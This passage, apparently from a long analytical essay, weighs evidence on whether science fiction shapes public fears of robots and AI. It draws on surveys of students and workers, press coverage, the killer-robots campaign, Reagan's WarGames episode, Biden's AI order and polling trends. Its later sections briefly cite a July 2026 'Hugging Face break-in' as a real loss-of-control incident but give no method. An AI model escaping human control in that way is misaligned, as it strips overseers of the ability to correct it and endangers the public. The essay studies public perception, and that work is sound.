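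Vicsek and Pinter conclude that fiction affected what students could imagine more than what they believed. The students' descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes, and hardly any came from films. Vicsek and Pinter attribute this to a shortage of hopeful stories. They may be right, but disasters may be easier to describe than contentment whatever people have watched, and the study had no comparison group that had grown up with hopeful stories about robots.

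The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and talked more about their own use of AI, and about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. The two sets of interviews were with different people, so some of the change could be due to who took part. But the change fits Hughes and Kitzinger's explanation that people had less need of fiction to work out what GM food meant for them because they were already eating it. On that reasoning, AI resembled nanotechnology in 2008 and is now becoming more like GM food. For some students, though, using a fluent chatbot made the films seem more plausible.

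### Meeting a robot in the street

Bruckenberger, Weiss and colleagues (2013), in *The Good, The Bad, The Weird*, studied reactions to IURO, a robot that finds its way around a city by asking pedestrians for directions. They showed five people film clips and a video of IURO, and interviewed 15 passers-by who had met it or watched someone else meet it. They also surveyed 58 people online, mainly students, who saw it on video.

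Fiction had raised expectations. The five people in the focus group called robots "iron idiots" but expected them to match or exceed human abilities, and the robot IURO's speech disappointed them. Nearly all the passers-by said they disliked science fiction films, yet nearly all mentioned R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. They wished IURO were smaller and had hands, but found it friendly.

It is unclear whether meeting a robot reduced people's fear. None of the 15 passers-by was worried about safety, and all of them said that robots could never turn against humanity, whereas 24 of the 58 people online thought they might. But nobody had asked the passers-by for their views beforehand, they were on average about 18 years older than the online group, and they were answering an interviewer in person. Nearly all the members of the focus group also ruled out a robot revolt, although they had seen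 IURO only on a screen. Bruckenberger and colleagues present the idea that contact would reduce fear as an assumption.

They are more confident that people's fears come from films, although only two of the five people in the focus group thought fiction had influenced them. One expectation in that group was that people should always be able to turn a robot off. They could have learned to expect this from HAL or from using ordinary machines such as lawnmowers.

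The online survey shows that people can believe in a danger without feeling afraid. Although 24 people thought that robots might one day turn against humanity, only four associated real robots with negative feelings.

*Robots in the Danger Zone* (Robb, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) reports a study with a comparison group. At a Royal Society exhibition in 2019, visitors steered small robots that stood in for the large machines used on offshore energy platforms. Seeing the exhibit affected younger people's views about the future of robots in dangerous workplaces, but not older people's. The questions were about how dangerous the jobs were and who would do them, not about fear of robots.

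People can also be uneasy about robots for reasons unrelated to fiction. In *Robots in the City* (2026), 25 people in Korea judged how safe streets with robots would feel, and 15 explained what had mattered most to them. Those who saw a risk wrote about narrow roads, malfunctions and not knowing where a robot would go next. One man's worry about humanoid robots came from a YouTube video of one thrashing after a fall. A woman in her twenties wrote only that it would be very scary to meet one at night, so the source of her fear is unclear.

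### Workers who share a workplace with robots

Few of the people in these studies had worked beside a robot. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 hourly workers in 16 American warehouses belonging to one online retailer. Some warehouses used robots that carry goods alongside workers or bring shelves to them, some used conveyor belts, and some had workers pull carts by hand. The jobs and products were otherwise much the same.

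Workers in the robot warehouses reported less control over their work, less support from colleagues and supervisors, more alienation and more worry about losing their jobs than workers in the cart warehouses. The robots' design could explain all of these differences, because the robots set the route, keep workers apart and show them their productivity in real time. Kowalski also cites research at Amazon, where workers worried about surveillance and job losses and found it hard to talk across the gaps between work stations.

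The conveyor warehouses provide an accidental test of fiction's influence. If films about robots caused these workers' insecurity, robots should make them more insecure than conveyor belts do, because conveyor belts feature far less often in films. Kowalski found no significant difference between the two. With only 16 warehouses, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that workers respond mainly to what a machine does to their job.

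Workers reported insecurity even though the company did not lay anyone off after bringing in the robots. They may have begun to worry after watching a machine take over part of the job, or they may have picked up the fear of being replaced from news reports or from fiction, where obsolescence is a common theme. Kowalski's questionnaire did not cover fiction, so it cannot separate these explanations.

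*It's not all Bad* (Schneiders and Papachristos, 2022) compared 62 North American industrial workers who had robots at work with 32 who did not. Higher numbers in the table mean stronger agreement.

| Belief | Robots at work | No robots at work |
|---|---|---|
| Robots steal people's jobs (1–4) | 2.76 | 2.25 |
| Robots can boost job opportunities (1–4) | 3.21 | 2.75 |
| My job could be automated (1–7) | 5.62 | 4.57 |
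| I fear losing my own job to robots (1–7) | 4.19 | 4.46 |

The first three differences are statistically significant. Workers with robots also had a more favourable opinion of robots overall. Seeing what the machines could do seems to have left these workers more impressed and more convinced that robots would replace people. The difference in fear was not significant, but the groups were so small that the study would probably have missed a difference below about 0.6 standard deviations. Schneiders and Papachristos attribute the favourable opinions to exposure to robots, but they questioned people only once, and workers who dislike robots may avoid or leave factories that have them.

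The "fear of robots" scale is about unemployment, so a worker with the highest possible score might have no fear of the machine itself.

Greater familiarity with AI does not always reassure people. For *My Boss the Computer* (2021), Mantello, Ho and colleagues surveyed 1,015 students at a Japanese university and found that 52% were concerned about being managed by AI. Students who considered themselves familiar with AI were more positive. But the paper also cites a survey of 120 employees in New Zealand, in which those more aware of how smart machines might affect their jobs were less committed to their employers and less satisfied with their careers. Understanding how a scheduling program works may make it less mysterious, but knowing that it assigns shifts gives an employee a new reason to worry.

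Robots can be welcome where the work is dangerous. In *Enhancing Worker Safety in Harbors Using Quadruped Robots* (2026), most of the harbour workers interviewed were enthusiastic. They suggested using drones to inspect cranes, which people currently do while hanging in the air. A few were worried about their jobs, and some doubted that robots would be precise enough. In *Communicating Through Avatars in Industry 5.0* (2025), a focus group study about giving industrial robots an on-screen character, one participant objected to monitoring, calling recording and sharing data "a no-go, for sure".

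Workers who have practical concerns about machines still treat them as if they had minds. Sauppé and Mutlu (2015) observed and interviewed people at three factories and found that workers related to a robot co-worker as a social being. Fiction might encourage this, but it may not be the reason, since people also talk to cars and printers.

The largest recent dispute began in January 2026, when the union at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai warned of "employment shocks" from a plan to put Atlas, a humanoid robot, on its assembly lines from 2028. The union said no robot would enter the workplace without an agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Labor Union Sounds Alarm on Plan to Deploy Humanoid Robots* (2026). ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* reports that the union also accused the company of cutting staff to raise profits and objected to it moving production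 to the United States. On 15 July workers began a partial strike, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) describes as the first in the world's car industry to halt a plant over humanoid robots.

ClubAlfa's *Hyundai's sci-fi nightmare* reports that the striking workers wanted guarantees against mass layoffs and worse conditions, along with 30% of the previous year's net profit. The reference to science fiction came from a journalist. Some of the strikers may well find Atlas sinister, but a union has to ask for things an employer can grant, so its public statements are a poor guide to its members' private fears.

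## Science fiction in the news, in campaigns and in government

Someone who never watches science fiction can still come across its machines in a newspaper headline or a campaign leaflet. Fiction could also affect the law without changing public opinion, if it frightened a president. These influences are harder to study than the effects of watching a film, because researchers cannot randomly assign a country a different press or leader. The evidence is mostly counts of articles and the recollections of people who took part.

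### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

If newspapers pass on a fear from fiction, their articles should express more worry about AI as journalists connect it with science fiction more often. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. They picked out about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. For each one, they paid three people to judge how optimistic it was and mark any hopes or fears it expressed.

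As measured by the newspaper's keyword "science fiction", the genre's link with AI was strongest in the early 1990s, before the rise in fear of losing control of AI. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and took off in late 2009. Fear of losing control became far more common only in the later years, when its share of AI articles was more than three times its level in the 1980s.

They rose together by another measure, the share of AI articles that discussed AI in fiction. Both results can be right, because the keyword measure compares AI articles with everything else the paper printed in the same five years. Even a shared rise would not show that fiction was the cause. The worried articles that Fast and Horvitz quote are about real people, including a group of computer scientists who debated limits on research in 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three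 to one over the whole period.

The figures for loss of control are based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if at least one of the three readers marked it, and when they checked this rule on military fears, about one marking in five was wrong. They also gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples in their definition of loss of control. If the readers saw those examples, they may have been more likely to mark a paragraph that mentioned a film.

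Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in comments on Reddit between 2010 and 2015. This suggests the trend was not limited to one newspaper, but the commenters could have been reacting to the news, to films or to the same scientists as the journalists.

### Robots in newspaper pictures

Critics often complain that editors illustrate every article about AI with a humanoid robot. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs*, using 818 pictures from six German national newspapers and magazines. They compared 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

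People were the most common subject in both periods, at about 45% of everything the researchers identified in the pictures. They were usually the scientists, managers or artists in the story. The share of robots fell from 16% to 7%, while the share of computers rose from 9% to 13%. Only 8% of the later articles about generative AI, which produces text or images, had a picture of a robot.

However, the number of pictures more than quadrupled, from 150 to 668, so the percentages work out to about 35 robots in 2019 and 67 in the later year. Someone who read all six publications would have seen almost twice as many robots in the later year. Nearly all the later robots were humanoid.

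Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues studied only serious publications, and only articles with AI in the headline or subtitle. They cite an automated analysis of articles gathered by the website AI Topics, in which robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. The complaint may therefore be fair about some of the press. It is unclear whether the pictures frighten anyone. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, even pictures of Skynet and Ultron had no significant effect on their own.

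### Why campaigners chose "killer robots"

In 2012 Human Rights Watch published "Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots", a report against weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, admitted in Nextgov's *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?* (2014) that the phrase "killer robots" was meant "to be provocative and get attention".

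The campaigners wanted the attention that science fiction brings, but they didn't want the weapons to seem unreal. Shortly before the campaign began in 2013, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of its organisers, insisted that the weapons were "not science fiction" (Common Dreams, 2013).

Charli Carpenter wrote in Good Authority that as early as 2007 the press was using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to describe autonomous weapons. When worried scientists first asked disarmament groups for help, the groups turned them down because of the hype, fearing that people would treat the issue as science fiction. These stories therefore seem to have delayed the campaign before they helped to publicise it.

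This is some of the better evidence that fiction can influence politics, because it concerns a decision and the reasons of the people who made it. The disarmament groups only had to believe that other people would associate the weapons with films, whether or not the films had frightened the public. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), a study of the campaign, points out that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely observe it.

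The campaign's opponents also thought the name was powerful. At a conference that Carpenter attended, the roboticist Ronald Arkin accused the campaigners of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Another expert, Nils Melzer, began a presentation with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be more objective. But the name made no measurable difference to support for a ban in Young and Carpenter's survey experiment. Carpenter thinks it affected press coverage, which would have helped the campaign reach people who already disliked the weapons.

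### Commissioning different stories

Groups that warn about AI in general want people to take a real danger seriously, and a picture of the Terminator's red-eyed skeleton can make it look silly. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, complained in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Javorsky objects that the Terminator makes people imagine a machine with a malevolent soul, which real AI doesn't have.

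The institute now pays for other kinds of fiction. In its Worldbuilding Competition, teams imagine futures with friendly AI. The institute also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022, for television scripts about fair uses of AI. One of the successful scripts is a rare hopeful story about industrial AI, in which AI moves all manufacturing and heavy infrastructure off the planet so that nature can recover. In the winning script, AI serves everyone in a town equally until somebody commits a murder.

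The murder suggests that hopeful AI is hard to write because a town with no serious problems gives a scriptwriter little to work with, which is Hermann's point about drama. Readers may also disagree about what is hopeful. In one of the competition's futures, a central AI distributes goods fairly, which is close to the arrangement that horrifies Byerley in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict".

These projects rest on the belief that stories change what people think of AI. Scientific American cites Nader and colleagues' survey as evidence that entertainment "strongly shapes" perceptions, but the survey found no link between entertainment and belief in an AI takeover. The article describes no test of whether the commissioned stories affected their readers or viewers. A prize-winning script may also never reach an audience close to the size of *Terminator 2*'s.

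### Extinction, jobs and a real incident

Campaigners have also tested which warnings work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,063 people responded to messages about different risks from AI. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, while messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group.

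Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly AI can improve and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. Films offer a comparison, but in their view it makes the danger seem like a superhero villain's plot. If they are right, the *Terminator* films may make some people less worried about losing control of AI. The message test could not establish this because it compared topics and did not vary what people had watched.

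They do accept that fiction can mobilise people, and give the example of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. They argue that the film worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War, so the destruction was not remote from human experience. If they are right, a story about rogue AI should become more persuasive once people know of a real case.

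Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026, in which liberal and conservative Americans used dials to rate a script live. In late July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in. Those participants were often horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible.

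They also started mentioning fiction, including *2001*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film in which trucks and other machines attack people. The participants had presumably known these films for years but brought them up after hearing about a real event, which suggests they were using the films to make sense of the news.

The break-in may well have been what persuaded people, but only a test that changed nothing else could confirm it. Engagious gives no number of participants and no scores. The second script also admitted that the risks sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which could have prompted the film references and made people less defensive. Other arguments changed between the rounds too, with "AI is dehumanizing" replacing "AI is making people dumber".

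The participants supported the proposed regulations in both rounds, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may want companies to report dangerous incidents just because they distrust the companies.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, recounts the best-known case of a film influencing technology policy. On Saturday 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinking he has found a new game, and almost starts a nuclear war. The following Wednesday, Reagan described the plot at a meeting about missiles and arms talks, and asked the country's top military officer, General John Vessey, whether it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him, "the problem is much worse than you think."

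Kaplan writes that the question set off a series of memos, studies and working groups. These led to NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government communications and computers, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy in Washington".

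Officials had been working on the problem for years, however:

- **1967:** Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned that anyone who broke into one part of a shared network could roam through the rest.
- **1976:** A presidential directive ordered plans to protect private as well as government communications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012).
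- **1977:** President Carter issued a further directive on protecting telecommunications, PD-24.
- **Around 1980:** The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, set up a Computer Security Center at the Pentagon's request.

NSDD-145 began as a revision of Carter's directive, PD-24. A small group first met to rewrite it on 29 August 1983, almost twelve weeks after Reagan's question, according to a CIA official's note accompanying an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official considered the inclusion of computers a significant change.

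That timing could mean that Reagan's question led officials to reopen the old policy and add computers to it, or that they were going to revise it anyway because computers and telephone networks were merging. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives the merging of these technologies and their use by foreign spies as its reasons. It doesn't mention the film, but a president would hardly cite one in a security directive, so the omission is weak evidence against the film's influence.

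The film's plot also came partly from the experts. The screenwriters had asked Ware whether a teenager could reach a military computer by telephone. He told them it was possible, because some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. The president therefore learned of Ware's old warning through the film, and he asked the Pentagon about it. Donald Latham, who prepared the answer and later drafted the directive, had worked for the NSA and knew how such break-ins worked. *WarGames* probably helped bring a known problem to the attention of the top of the government, rather than creating a fear of it.

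Reagan asked about the break-in in *WarGames*, not about the AI. In the second half of the film, the military computer keeps trying to win its game with real missiles because it cannot tell the game from reality. Reagan's directive deals with spying and unauthorised access, and does not cover machines acting on their own. Congress later removed much of the power the directive had given the NSA, out of concern for civil liberties.

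### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, the day President Joe Biden signed an order on AI, Associated Press reporters Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine at the start. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

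Reed's remark sounds like a joke and implies that Biden was already concerned. News coverage soon made the claim stronger. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, and Modern Diplomacy's *White House says ‘Mission* (2023) reported that his concerns had intensified after the film.

The rest of Boak and O'Brien's story gives many other reasons for Biden to act. He had discussed AI twice with his Cabinet, seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. In June, before the film opened, he told a meeting of campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. On 21 July, less than two weeks after the film opened, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, as Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments and Develops Broader Executive* (2023)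 records. In its announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said that an executive order was already in development.

Biden's order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and called for labels on AI-generated material. Boak and O'Brien connect the labels to his alarm about fake images and voices. The Entity imitates a voice in the film too, but a real demonstration had given Biden reason to worry.

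### Why the order of events proves so little

Presidents watch many films and sign many orders, so some films will precede a related order by chance. Suppose a president watches 50 films a year, and one in 25 concerns a technology on which officials are already drafting a policy. Over a four-year term, eight films would seem to have inspired a policy, even if none had any influence. Journalists would write about the best match and ignore the other 199 films.

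A stronger case needs evidence of the steps between the film and the policy. Kaplan provides some for Reagan by giving the date of the question, the name of the person who had to answer it and the reply, but for Biden there is only Reed's remark. A detail in either policy that could only have come from the film would also help, like the clones who blink together in Hughes and Kitzinger's focus group. Neither policy contains an obvious example.

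The film could still have had a real influence, but only on the directive's timing. If Reagan had watched a different film that night, the government might have written much the same directive in 1986, or one that left out computers, but there is no way to test this.

### Whether concern moved with events, use or films

Polls from before ChatGPT are hard to compare with later ones because they asked different questions. In 2015 Liang and Lee asked Americans how much they feared autonomous robots and AI. A British poll from the same year, cited by Fast and Horvitz, found that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. In polls from 2023 and 2025, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. This does not show that fear doubled, since being "concerned" is a weaker claim than calling AI a threat to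 humanity.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans the same question about how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52% in August 2023 and was 50% in June 2025.

Most of the change therefore happened within eight months, which is too fast for cultivation. A reaction to events fits much better, since during those months people first tried chatbots and prominent researchers warned of extinction. But the killer-doll film *M3GAN* and the *Mission: Impossible* film also came out between the two surveys, so the timing alone cannot rule out films as a cause.

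AI use alone does not explain the pattern either. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while concern hardly changed. Use could have reassured some people and alarmed others, leaving overall concern unchanged. Researchers could detect this with a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, but not with polls that question new respondents each time.

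Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023. Searches rose in late August 2025, after news reports linked chatbots to suicides. Searches measure attention, not fear, but they suggest that harm to one identifiable family drew more attention than warnings of a danger to everyone.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would be a good test of whether a real loss of control changes opinion. Pollsters would have to ask whether people had heard of it, because most of Engagious' participants had not, even in August. The national average could stay the same while people who knew about the break-in became much more worried. But comparing them with everyone else would again raise the problem of self-selection, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it.

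Events can also change what old films mean to people. On 20 September 2026, NPR broadcast "The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming", a discussion of killer AI in cinema by Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*. According to its summary, the films feel "more real than ever". If people who remember HAL became more afraid after July 2026 because news of the break-in made HAL seem realistic, a survey would find a link between the film and their fear, even though the break-in caused the increase.
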